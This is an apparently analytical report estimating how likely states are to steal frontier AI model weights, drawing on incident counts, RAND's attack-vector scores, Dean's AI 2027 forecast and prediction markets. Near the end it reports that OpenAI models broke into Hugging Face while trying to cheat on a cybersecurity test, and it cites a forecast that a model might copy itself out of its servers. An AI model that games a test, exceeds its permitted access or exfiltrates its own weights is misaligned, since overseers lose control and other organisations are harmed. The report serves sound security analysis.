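Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a break-in at Fireworks AI, a startup that runs AI models for other companies, affected the "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited set of accounts. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the exposed data, which may be a looser description of the same files. Fireworks, which disclosed the break-in in early October, linked it to a cybercriminal group. Because the case involves criminals and a hosting company, it doesn't belong in a count of state thefts from leading developers. Including it would require widening the denominator to every company that hosts models, a much larger group.

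Distillation gives the largest numbers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the labs of using proxy networks and fake accounts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent AI progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes another committee's proposal that the Commerce Department treat such extraction as industrial espionage.

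With that label, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, would each have at least one theft on record, since the US agencies' warning reported by eSecurity Planet covers models from all four. The scale of distillation may be weak evidence that the accused labs don't have the original weights, since a lab that had them would have less reason to collect millions of answers. But an intelligence service might have the weights without sharing them with commercial labs.

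### No confirmed state theft in 20 developer-years

In autumn 2026, Ro Khanna sent letters to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. If the companies answer, their replies could provide the first count of attempts, which cannot be worked out from a count of successes. Alper reports that the companies did not respond immediately. Alper also mentions a few known cases of stolen weights, but gives no names and does not attribute the thefts to any state.

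Taking those five companies from 2023 to 2026, and counting part-years as whole ones, gives 20 developer-years. No company or government has publicly confirmed that a state stole weights in any of them. A clean record does not mean a rate of zero, but it makes high rates unlikely. If the true rate is λ thefts per developer per year, the chance of seeing none in 20 developer-years is exp(−20λ). The usual convention is to reject any rate that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

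exp(−20λ) = 0.05, so 20λ = ln 20 ≈ 3 and λ ≈ 0.15.

Under the rule of three, if no events occur in n years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is about 3/n. A yearly rate of 0.15 gives each developer a 1 − exp(−0.15), or 14%, chance of at least one event in a year.

The bound is the highest rate consistent with the record, and far lower rates fit the record better. To turn the bound into a degree of belief, an analyst needs a starting opinion about the rate. An analyst who initially considered all rates equally plausible would now be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.15, and would expect it to be 0.05 on average. An analyst who initially expected theft to be very rare would end up with a lower figure.

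This calculation assumes that every theft becomes public. If only 30% do, public thefts occur at a rate of 0.3λ, and the absence of known thefts limits that rate to 0.15. The bound on λ is then 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, a yearly chance of about 39%. This is the same bound that six developer-years without a theft would give if every theft became public, instead of the 20 observed.

A single confirmed theft would change the figures. The analyst then looks for the rate at which seeing one theft or none has a 5% chance. Writing m for the expected number of public thefts, the condition is

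exp(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05,

which gives m ≈ 4.74. Dividing by 20 gives an upper bound of 0.24 if every theft becomes public, and dividing by six gives 0.79 if 30% do.

| Share of thefts that become public | Upper bound with none confirmed | Yearly chance | Upper bound with one confirmed | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.15 | 14% | 0.24 | 21% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 39% | 0.79 | 55% |
| 10% | 1.5 | 78% | 2.4 | 91% |

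Counting one confirmed theft instead of none raises the upper bound on the theft rate by about 60%, while assuming that 30% of thefts become public, instead of all of them, more than triples it. One confirmed theft would matter more for the lower bound, because it would rule out a rate of zero. The simplest estimate would then be one theft in 20 developer-years, or 0.05 per developer per year, and 0.17 if 30% of thefts become public.

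At the invented developer's rate of 0.19 thefts a year, the 20 developer-years in this record would produce 3.8 thefts on average. If every theft became public, the chance of a record with no thefts would be 2%. If 30% did, the expected number of public thefts would be 1.1 and the chance of a record with none would be 32%. The public record therefore contradicts the guess only if nearly all thefts become public.

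Some of the 20 developer-years also provide less evidence than others. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for most of the period, so a thief had little reason to steal them. Without Meta there are 16 developer-years, and the upper bound assuming full publicity rises to 0.19. Developers were less tempting targets in 2023 than in 2026, so the early years provide less evidence about today's rate.

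### How many thefts become public

The 30% is an assumption. The true share may be lower for states if the experts RAND interviewed are right that few well-resourced state attacks become public. But they were speaking about attacks in general, and a theft of weights might be easier to notice because the files are so large.

Firms often discover intrusions late. F5 learned in August 2025 that an intruder had long-term access to its systems, and announced it in October, after the US Justice Department had approved a delay. Some intrusions become public only through leaks. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British intelligence services were copying data from private cables between Google's data centres. The count of five excludes this case because it came from a leak and not from a company or government announcement. Because intrusions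 can take time to become public, a theft of weights in 2025 or 2026 may not yet have surfaced, and the absence of known thefts in those years is less reassuring than it is for 2023.

Disclosure also depends on what the thief took. OpenAI's executives told staff about the forum breach in April 2023 but did not announce it, partly because the hacker had taken no customer information. The New York Times made it public in July 2024. When Mixpanel, an analytics supplier, leaked data about OpenAI's customers, such as their approximate location and browser, OpenAI published a notice and began informing those affected. Laws and contracts often require firms to tell people about lost personal data, but may not require them to disclose the theft of a training method. None of the three incidents at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic became public through the company's own announcement. The press reported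 two, and the third became public when prosecutors brought the Ding case.

Some of the apparent rise in state intrusions after 2020 may come from better reporting under new disclosure rules. Since December 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission has required listed companies to report a material security incident within four business days of judging it material. Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise both used the new reporting form in January 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies for most of the period, so the rule did not cover them.

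A company may disclose an intrusion without anyone ever identifying who was behind it. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in 2024 that someone might have accessed secrets stored on its Spaces platform. SC Media covered the disclosure in *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform* but could not learn where the intrusion came from. An analyst who leaves all such cases out of a count of state intrusions assumes that states carried out none of them.

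Anthropic's own assessment makes it harder to credit developers' defences for the absence of known thefts. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was insufficient against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the required level. If that is right, either states have made few serious attempts or some thefts remain hidden. These explanations imply very different risks for next year, and the public record is not enough to tell them apart.

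### Whether the past still applies

Using a base rate also means assuming that next year will resemble the years in the count. AI may already have made that assumption wrong by making attacks easier. According to eWeek, CrowdStrike found that attackers had used AI-generated scripts to extract stored passwords faster and to erase traces of their break-ins, but this finding does not provide a rate of theft.

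AI probably helps small criminal groups more than intelligence services, because a service with 100 trained operators already has the skills that a model supplies. If so, past intrusion rates are most outdated for OC1 to OC3 attackers, although states could still use AI to run more campaigns at once.

Events in 2026 are consistent with this picture but do not prove it. *AI-powered campaign steals 50k secrets from 400 orgs* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes the theft of passwords, tokens and keys from companies and universities around the world. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that testers from the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code. Because this was a security test, it does not count as a theft, but it is direct evidence about how susceptible a leading developer's source code is.

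AI also makes it harder to tell who is responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion in July that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). An analyst who had taken the attack's sophistication as a sign of state involvement would have been wrong. In November an intruder breached an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, apparently with Artex, an AI-driven attack tool. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that early signs pointed to China but that no official had named a culprit. If criminals and states use the same tools, fewer intrusions will be publicly attributed.

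Defenders use AI too. Hugging Face, for example, detected and analysed its intruder largely with AI tools. Better detection lowers the number of successful thefts but raises the share that victims notice, so the public count of thefts could rise while the true rate falls.

If the threat is changing, an analyst can count only recent years, but this leaves less data. The ten large firms had four state intrusions in 60 firm-years from 2020 to 2025, or 6.7% a year, and three in 30 from 2023 to 2025, or 10%. The same test gives a range of 2% to 29% for 2023 to 2025, compared with 1% to 7% for the whole period. An analyst who thinks that only 2026 resembles the future has ten firm-years. Even if none of the ten firms disclosed a state intrusion that year, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3 intrusions per firm, or a 26% chance that a given firm has at least one in a year.

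## RAND's estimates of which attacks would succeed

Counts of past intrusions leave out failed attacks, so they can't give a success rate. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* uses expert estimates instead. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to a model's weights, and scores each for the five grades of operation from OC1 to OC5. Each score represents a range of probabilities. RAND designed the scores to help decide which protections each security level needs, so an analyst can't simply use them as the susceptibility figure that the FAIR analysis had to guess.

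### How RAND made the table

The 38 vectors fall into nine groups. Four run unauthorised code on the company's machines, four use compromised credentials such as passwords, four undermine the system that controls access, and three go around it. Five are specific to AI, three involve difficult access to data or networks, such as wiretaps, seven require physical access, three go through suppliers, and five rely on human intelligence work. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

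RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, six worked on information security in government national security posts, and the rest were security industry figures, independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The experts first used RAND's scale to estimate how feasible the attacks were. RAND then showed them its draft scores, asked for corrections, and finally held workshops where the experts could debate in person.

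Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The published score is therefore RAND's judgement of the "center of mass" of opinion, and others can't recompute it as an average. RAND also discarded claims contradicted by known cases, such as a claim that attackers of a certain grade can't do something they have already done.

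The scores run from 1 to 5. The table below gives the band for each score and how many of the 38 vectors receive it.

| Score | Chance of success | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 20% | 28 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 20–40% | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | 40–60% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| 4 | 60–80% | 0 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | More than 80% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 20 |

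Unpatched software, exposed credentials, and social engineering (tricking staff into helping) are the only vectors that give amateurs a 40% or higher chance of success. A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states would succeed more than 80% of the time with 20 of the 38 vectors. The only 1 in the OC4 column is for military takeover of the site.

### What a score assumes

RAND's scores are for attacks on an average technology company with only widely available security, equivalent to SL1. If an attack vector consists of defeating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes the company has that defence. A leading AI developer probably has better protection than this, so most of the scores should overstate an attacker's chances against it. RAND gives no scores for a victim at SL2 or above.

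Each score assumes an attacker with the staff, time and budget of its grade. Budgets range from $1,000 for OC1 to $1 billion for OC5. Where a grade contains several types of attacker, the score reflects the type that is best at that vector. This matters most for OC3, where the score for one vector may reflect a criminal gang and the score for another a disloyal employee, so the OC3 column as a whole doesn't describe any real attacker.

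An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if further attacks have to follow. Running code on a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count. Each estimate is the probability that the weakness exists at the victim, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to do so, given the cost and risk, if the theft requires it.

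### Three rows of the table

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 (up to 20%) | 2 (20–40%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 (up to 20%) | 1 (up to 20%) | 4 (60–80%) | 4 (60–80%) | 5 (over 80%) |
| Incorrect configuration or security policy | 2 (20–40%) | 2 (20–40%) | 3 (40–60%) | 3 (40–60%) | 3 (40–60%) |

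A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker doesn't yet know about, so no fix exists. Amateurs rarely manage to use one, while a routine operation by a leading intelligence service usually would. This difference is largely due to money and skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, citing the 2024 report, give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day. An OC1 budget is too small for even the cheapest, an OC2 budget is just enough for it, and an OC4 budget covers any of them. A purchased zero-day also tends to stay usable for years. A 2017 RAND study found that an average of 6.9 years passed between an exploit developer discovering a zero-day and an outsider disclosing it.

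For bribery, the score rises from 1 at OC2 to 4 at OC3. The larger budget probably explains part of this, since $1 million is a more persuasive bribe than $10,000. Insiders in OC3 may explain the rest, because an employee who already wants to cooperate doesn't need a bribe. OC4 has 90 more people and $9 million more than OC3, but its score stays in the same 60–80% band.

Attacks that exploit configuration errors, such as a server left open to the internet, succeed at nearly the same rate whoever the attacker is. The budget grows a millionfold from OC1 to OC5, but the chance of success rises by only one band, because a larger budget doesn't cause the victim to make mistakes. If only half of average technology companies have made an exploitable error, even the best-funded attacker will succeed this way at most half the time.

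### Why a score is not a probability of theft

A score of 5 for social engineering means that a state would very probably trick an employee in a way that brings it closer to the weights. The state may still have to reach the right server, get past monitoring and move terabytes of data out. The score also does not measure how many such operations a developer faces each year.

The scores don't map directly onto FAIR's tree either. FAIR separates the attacker's decision to act from the chance that the attack works, whereas RAND includes willingness in the score. For example, military takeover scores only 2 for OC5. The most capable states could presumably seize an office building, so the low score must largely reflect their reluctance. An analyst who used this score as susceptibility and also lowered the threat event frequency to account for reluctance would count that reluctance twice.

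The width of the bands matters most at the bottom of the scale, where a score of 1 covers true chances of success of both 1% and 20%. Over ten operations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 10%, in the first case and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, in the second. RAND describes a score of 1 as "likely infeasible" and normally requires a specific protection at the matching security level only when the score is higher. It softens this rule by also requiring several layers of defence and by adjusting the levels in consultation with experts.

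This rule depends heavily on a few borderline judgements. Nine vectors (RAND says eight in its text) score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, including side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's emissions), armed break-ins and planting a job candidate. Whether a company aiming for SL3 has to defend specifically against one of these attacks depends on whether its OC3 score is 1 or 2.

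### Trying several routes at once

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that attackers typically chain several vectors, in sequence or in parallel, so an analyst will want to combine scores. For example, a state's intelligence service might try four routes into a company at the same time: a configuration error, an alternative login system with weaker security, a supplier that holds sensitive information, and a planted job candidate. All four have a score of 3 for OC4, so this example uses the middle of that band, 50%, for each.

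If the routes are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴ ≈ 6%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. If they always succeed or fail together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 50%, the same as for a single route.

Reality probably lies between the two. Suppose that half of all companies are careless, so that each route works 80% of the time against them, and the other half are careful, so that each works 20% of the time. Every route still succeeds 50% of the time on average, as the score requires. The chance that at least one works is

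0.5 × (1 − 0.2⁴) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁴) = 79%.

If the attacker instead needs all four to work, for example because each one defeats a separate layer of defence, the same assumptions have the opposite effect.

| Relation between the vectors | At least one of four succeeds | All four succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 94% | 6% |
| Linked by how careful the company is | 79% | 21% |
| Succeed or fail together | 50% | 50% |

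An analyst who wrongly assumes independence will therefore overstate the chance of finding a way in and understate the chance of getting through several layers. Understating the latter is more dangerous for a developer that relies on layered defences. RAND's *Cyber Mission Thread Analysis*, which deals with military missions, gives a reason to expect this error, which is that redundant components share vulnerabilities, so redundancy doesn't protect against a cyber attack. The assumption about dependence matters more here than the width of the band. Moving each chance from 40% to 60% raises the independent figure for all four from 3% to 13%, still far below 50%.

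Multiplying RAND's scores along a chain of attacks also counts the difficulty of the earlier attacks more than once, because the score for a later step already takes into account whether the attacker can carry out those attacks. The result makes the theft look less likely than the experts meant. RAND acknowledges that scoring attack vectors in isolation doesn't capture an attacker's ability to string them together.

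### The same method for secrets

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends this approach to algorithmic secrets, with 44 attack vectors in the same nine groups. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they added six vectors for secrets and carried over the rest from the weights list, but the lists don't match exactly. Password cracking and distillation are missing from the new list, while seduction and "front operations" are new. Physical access, human intelligence and difficult access to data or networks together account for 25 of the 44 vectors, compared with 15 of 38 for weights.

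Twenty experts took part, ten in person and ten by worksheet. Two weeks before a two-day workshop, they began rating how feasible each attack was and how well security measures would work against it. Eight people, either participants or other experts, also gave 45-minute interviews. The research team then calculated "gap scores", which compare the attackers' perceived capability with the perceived strength of the defences, to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, although the assets in question are research ideas.

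The 2026 study's ratings look like those of 2024, but they measure how widely participants agreed that an attack is feasible rather than its chance of success. Participants answered yes or no on each vector's feasibility, and the research team aggregated the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If every participant thought an attack had a 60% chance of working and therefore answered yes, it would presumably get the top score, whereas the 2024 probability bands for weights would give it a 3 or 4.

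The differences between the 2024 and 2026 studies are hard to interpret. In 2024, all five human intelligence vectors scored 1 for OC1 and OC2, but participants in 2026 rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. Software supply chain attacks, which compromise outside code that a company builds into its own software, scored 1 for amateurs (OC1) in 2024, but the 2026 participants judged them feasible even for amateurs. Part of the change makes sense because ideas leak more easily than weights. The passage of time and the yes-or-no format may explain the rest. The full 2026 scores would help, but the text refers readers to an appendix that the contents page lists as a guide to compartmentalisation.

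The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, are organised around compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that no one person has all of it. At ISL2, sensitive research is informally shared only with teams that need it. By ISL5, nobody is allowed to work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and staff may face travel restrictions and have to live on site.

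Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the framework "conditional rather than prescriptive". If a company wants to protect a given secret from a given grade of attacker, the framework sets out the security it would probably need. They don't estimate how often such attackers will try or how much harm the theft of a particular secret would do, and they leave companies to decide which secrets deserve protection. This avoids the numbers that are hardest to defend, but it also means that a company can follow the framework exactly and still not know whether ISL3 or ISL4 is worth the cost.

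### How far to trust the scores

The best argument for using expert judgement is that some of the experts, such as the six from government national security posts whom RAND interviewed, may know of attacks missing from counts of disclosed breaches. Numerical bands are also less ambiguous than colour ratings. RAND gave all the experts the same definition of success and reports where they disagreed.

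The experts disagreed much more about OC4 and OC5, the levels that matter most for theft by states, than about OC1 to OC3. Their opinions varied little on conventional hacking but a great deal on physical access, suppliers and human intelligence. Most agreed that the AI-specific scores were very uncertain. In the 2026 study, some participants with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protections were worth the money, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential, so a group with more members from either side would have produced different results.

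RAND's procedure may also have overstated how much the experts agreed. People who see a draft score before commenting tend to stay close to it, and an expert who suggested no change to a score may have agreed with it or had no opinion. The published table doesn't show how many experts supported each score.

No published study seems to have checked RAND's scores against outcomes, and events since 2024 provide only a weak check. RAND gave distillation a 2 for OC4 and marked it as an attack that could change very rapidly. Two years later, US agencies accused six companies of using it on a large scale. The accusations show that a score from 2024 can go out of date quickly, but they don't prove this one wrong, because it applies to a single operation and the companies may have made many attempts.

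A proper test would stage attacks on companies with SL1 protection. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from a 70% one takes about 40 attempts per vector, if an error rate of roughly one in ten is acceptable. If each attempt used the grade's full budget, the tests would cost $400,000 per vector for OC2, $40 million for OC3 and $400 million for OC4. Testers could check many of the amateur and professional scores at a reasonable price, though not those for extortion or armed break-ins. The OC4 and OC5 scores, which matter most for theft by states, will probably remain untested.

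## The AI 2027 security forecast and public forecasts of weight theft

RAND's scores describe single steps of an attack on an average company and have no dates. Dean uses RAND's scale to predict which level the leading American and Chinese developers will have reached at six dates between December 2024 and December 2027. His forecast supports the AI 2027 scenario, so it follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, through a story in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027. He forecasts weights and secrets separately because he expects secrets to be much harder to protect.

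### File size, bandwidth and the two-month limit

Dean's 95% test for a weights security level (WSL) covers only thefts that would finish in under two months, so the size of the file matters. A thief who has two months to move S terabytes needs an outgoing rate of

R = S / 2 terabytes per month.

A developer can therefore raise its level by keeping intruders away from the weights or by making that rate impossible to sustain. Dean thinks the main challenge in reaching WSL3 is restricting the fast internet connections out of the data centres.

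| Date | Size of the weights | Rate Dean lists, per month | Time to copy at that rate | Rate needed to finish in two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | 1 or 2 TB | 0.5 TB | 2 or 4 months | 0.5 or 1 TB |
| Dec 2025 | 4 TB | 1 TB | 4 months | 2 TB |
| Dec 2026 | 8 TB | 2.5 TB | 3.2 months | 4 TB |
| Apr 2027 | 10 TB | 5 TB | 2 months | 5 TB |
| Aug 2027 | 8 TB | 4 TB | 2 months | 4 TB |
| Dec 2027 | 5 TB | 2.5 TB | 2 months | 2.5 TB |

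Dean gives two different sizes for December 2024, and his rates for the next two dates are too low for his own definition. The corrected rates are slightly better for the defender, since a thief would need more bandwidth than Dean lists. But none of these rates is high. Five terabytes a month is about 15 megabits per second, which many home connections exceed, so the thief's main problem is avoiding notice.

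Ordinary traffic gives the thief some cover. If a model's users receive 500 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, that is 60 terabytes a month, and a thief taking 4 terabytes in that month would add only 7%. The developer can't cap traffic below what its customers use, so a cap alone leaves room for a thief who can disguise the file as answers. The thief can also shrink the file. Dean's sizes assume one byte for each learned number, and storing each number in half a byte would halve the transfer, usually with some loss of quality. Dean expects models to get smaller after April 2027 as training methods improve, which would make them easier to steal.

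The time limit also leaves out slow thefts. RAND's OC4 operations last a year, which at 2.5 terabytes a month is long enough to copy the 8-terabyte model of December 2026 almost four times. Yet a defence that held the thief to that rate would pass Dean's test, because the first copy would take more than three months. The limit makes sense in his scenario, where a model is out of date within months, but a regulator worried about a terrorist group getting a dangerous model a year late would need a longer one.

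### Secrets, spies and the Manhattan Project

For secrets, Dean replaces the time limit with a limit on the amount of information stolen. A developer meets a secrets security level (SSL) if it has a 95% chance of keeping the matching attacker from stealing more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most valuable kilobytes of information from the past month. One kilobyte is about 170 words of plain English. Bandwidth limits can't stop a leak that small, so Dean's estimate depends largely on people.

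He first estimates how many employees have privileged access, meaning authorised access to more than 10% of the top 20 kilobytes of the past month's secrets. He then assumes that about 0.5% of them are leaking to the other side, as spies or under coercion. He says this share is roughly consistent with the number of spies among the 1,000 most important employees of the Manhattan Project.

| OpenBrain | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
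|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees with privileged access | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Compromised employees | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Secrets level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

Dean expects the share of compromised staff to double to 1% by the end of 2026 as spies take more interest in AI. The number then falls because OpenBrain cuts access drastically, which it can do only because AI has taken over much of the research.

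The 0.5% is a base rate from a single project. Historians can name at least five Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project, which fits Dean's figure, but he does not list the ones he counts. One of the five, David Greenglass, was a machinist, and an analyst could reasonably leave him out of the top 1,000. If only the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall belong there, the rate is 0.2%. The count has also grown over time. Fuchs confessed in 1950, but George Koval's spying became widely known only in 2007, when Russia honoured him after his death.

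If each of n employees is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one spy is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 200 employees and p = 0.5%, the chance of at least one spy is 63%. Dean polled ten people in January 2025, and they put the chance at 51% for 200 top researchers in an American government project, even with selection designed to keep spies out. Their answer corresponds to p = 0.36%, which is close to the historical rate.

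In the last column of the table, Dean enters zero spies and SSL5, but the same formula casts doubt on these entries. With 100 employees, the chance of at least one spy is still 39% at Dean's rate and 30% at the poll's, and Dean writes that a single spy would make SSL5 almost impossible. Elsewhere in the forecast, he dates SSL5 to 2028.

### What the polls measured

Dean's best-known poll figure comes from an AI security workshop in Berkeley on 16 November 2024. Of 30 people, 27 responded to the statement that, before 2030, a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights" from an American company. Twenty-one agreed, four were neutral and two disagreed.

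The 78% is the share of people who agreed, not a probability of theft. Someone who thinks the chance is 55% and someone who thinks it is 95% would both agree. If agreeing means a probability above 50%, neutral means exactly 50% and disagreeing means less, the group's average probability could be between 46% and 89%. People who attend a workshop on AI security are also likely to worry about theft more than other security professionals do. The poll is good evidence that this group expected a theft, but it gives little support to any particular probability.

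In the same poll, 17 of the 27 agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights unless it had government help and also faced legal pressure or strong incentives. Fifteen disagreed that the government could get a whole AI development effort to SL5 within six months if it made this its top defence priority, with a budget above $100 billion.

The January 2025 poll, held over Zoom, collected probabilities. Dean reports ten participants and a 90% response rate, which may mean nine answers. On average, they gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would learn within a month if a state stole model weights in 2027, and a 41.5% chance that a data centre on the scale of Stargate, OpenAI's large computing project, would meet SL5 before 2028.

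Dean raised both figures because AI progresses faster in his scenario than the participants may have assumed. In the forecast, the government learns of the theft within a month, and OpenBrain reaches WSL5 at the end of 2027. The scenario follows a single path, so an event with a 47% chance can simply happen in it. China's theft of OpenBrain's best model in early 2027 is also part of that path. Dean gives no probability for it, and the date is not his estimate of when a theft becomes more likely than not.

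### The predicted levels and later reports

Dean predicted WSL2 for the leading American company at the end of 2025 and WSL3 at the end of 2026. A second version of his table gives 2.7 and 3.3. His main reason for the low level in 2025 was that about 1,000 employees could handle the weights in their daily work, which left the company open to insiders.

Later reports broadly fit the forecast. *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, says some participants at its event on AI and cyber risk thought many developers' security was still close to that of a university or a startup, which suggests WSL2 or lower. The Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 in 2026, a level between Dean's two decimal figures.

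Anthropic's stated aims were higher than his forecast for 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's list of the attackers its ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop, which includes organised criminals, corporate spies, the company's own employees and state programmes that use untargeted techniques. This list is close to RAND's OC3. But the standard's aim is only to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts", with no percentage, and it is an aim rather than a tested defence.

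The agreement is only weak evidence of forecasting skill. Dean was essentially choosing between two grades for each date, and a forecast of no change during 2025 would have done as well. None of these reports applied his 95% test. To show with 95% confidence that a defence stops 95% of attacks, testers would have to stage 59 attacks and see every one fail, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. At the full OC3 budget of $1 million per attempt, this would cost $59 million.

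Dean's forecast also cannot yet be checked against the record of thefts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but the first theft he predicts comes more than a year after that.

### Public questions about theft

Metaculus and Manifold, two forecasting sites open to anyone, have both hosted questions about stolen model weights. Metaculus scores users on their forecasts, while Manifold users bet play money, and the price of a bet can be read as a probability.

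The broadest public forecast question, Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…*, covers any system from a frontier AI developer "stolen or leaked" before 2030. In late December 2024 it showed a crowd median of 65%, with six forecasters. The figure appeared beside the form where visitors enter their own guesses, so it may not be the real median. Including leaks as well as thefts should raise the probability. LLaMA leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and at even one leak every two years, the chance of another within five years would be 92%. Forecasters who said 65% must have expected fewer leaks or doubted that such cases would count.

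Two Manifold markets cover narrower questions. *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* resolves yes if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that a cyberattack took the weights of one of its proprietary models. It stood at 41% on 9 May 2026. *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a…* stood at 50% in December 2025, but only three people had traded, and such markets usually start at 50%.

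Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that in the July 2026 attack, two OpenAI models, one unreleased, broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, using at least three previously unknown security flaws. In Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*, 14 forecasters put the chance that the models also took OpenAI's own weights, and that someone confirms it before 2027, at 7% on 9 September 2026. Because the attack was already over, this figure reflects uncertainty about both what happened and what will come out. Dean had put the chance that OpenBrain's best model could copy itself out of its servers at under 1% for December 2026.

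| Source | What has to happen | Deadline | Does it have to become public? | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's workshop poll | A state steals frontier weights from a US company | 2030 | No | 78% of 27 people agreed |
| Metaculus, stolen or leaked | Anyone steals or leaks a frontier developer's weights | 2030 | Not in the wording, but in practice yes | 65% |
| Manifold, Russia | A sophisticated Russian group steals a very large model from a large developer | 2030 | Yes, with Russia named | 50% |
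| Manifold, announcement | A cyberattack takes proprietary weights from one of four companies | 2027 | Yes, by the victim | 41% |
| Metaculus, Hugging Face | OpenAI's models took its weights in July 2026 | 2027 | Yes | 7% |

Some of these figures are hard to reconcile. At a constant rate, 65% over five years implies 0.21 events a year, while Manifold's 41% over less than eight months implies 0.82, even though its conditions are far stricter. Thefts from earlier in the life of the bet could also count if a victim disclosed them in time, but this seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. Thin trading is a simpler explanation, since an automated account reported that its bet of 78 units of play money had moved the price from 43% to 40%.

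The Russian question has a similar problem. Nearly every theft that would resolve it as yes would also count for the Metaculus question on stolen or leaked weights. If both forecasts were right, there would be only a 15% chance of a leak, or a theft by Chinese spies, criminals or employees, without a publicly attributed Russian theft as well. The earlier count of state intrusions gives no reason to expect Russia to account for so much of the risk.

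A larger panel might do better. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. The highlights of its May and June 2026 survey, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), include cybercrime losses and government limits on AI releases but no figure for weight theft. An earlier survey covered security and geopolitics, but it is unclear whether it included questions about weight theft.

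Past accuracy is little help in choosing between these sources. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters gave a 1% chance that a leak or hack would release the weights of Meta's OPT-175B by 2023. No leak or hack did, but that is only weak evidence for 1% over 10%, since an event with a 10% chance also fails to happen nine times in ten. Two months after the deadline, the weights of another Meta model, LLaMA, leaked.

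### When a theft happens but nobody confirms it

These questions differ most in whether they resolve on a theft or on public knowledge of one. Even when the wording mentions only the theft, as in Metaculus's "stolen or leaked", the resolver can use only public evidence, so a forecaster who wants a good score should predict whether a theft will become public.

Suppose that the chance of a state stealing weights before 2030 is 50%, and that a theft has a 30% chance of becoming public before the deadline. If at most one theft happens, the chance that the question settles as Yes is

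0.5 × 0.3 = 15%.

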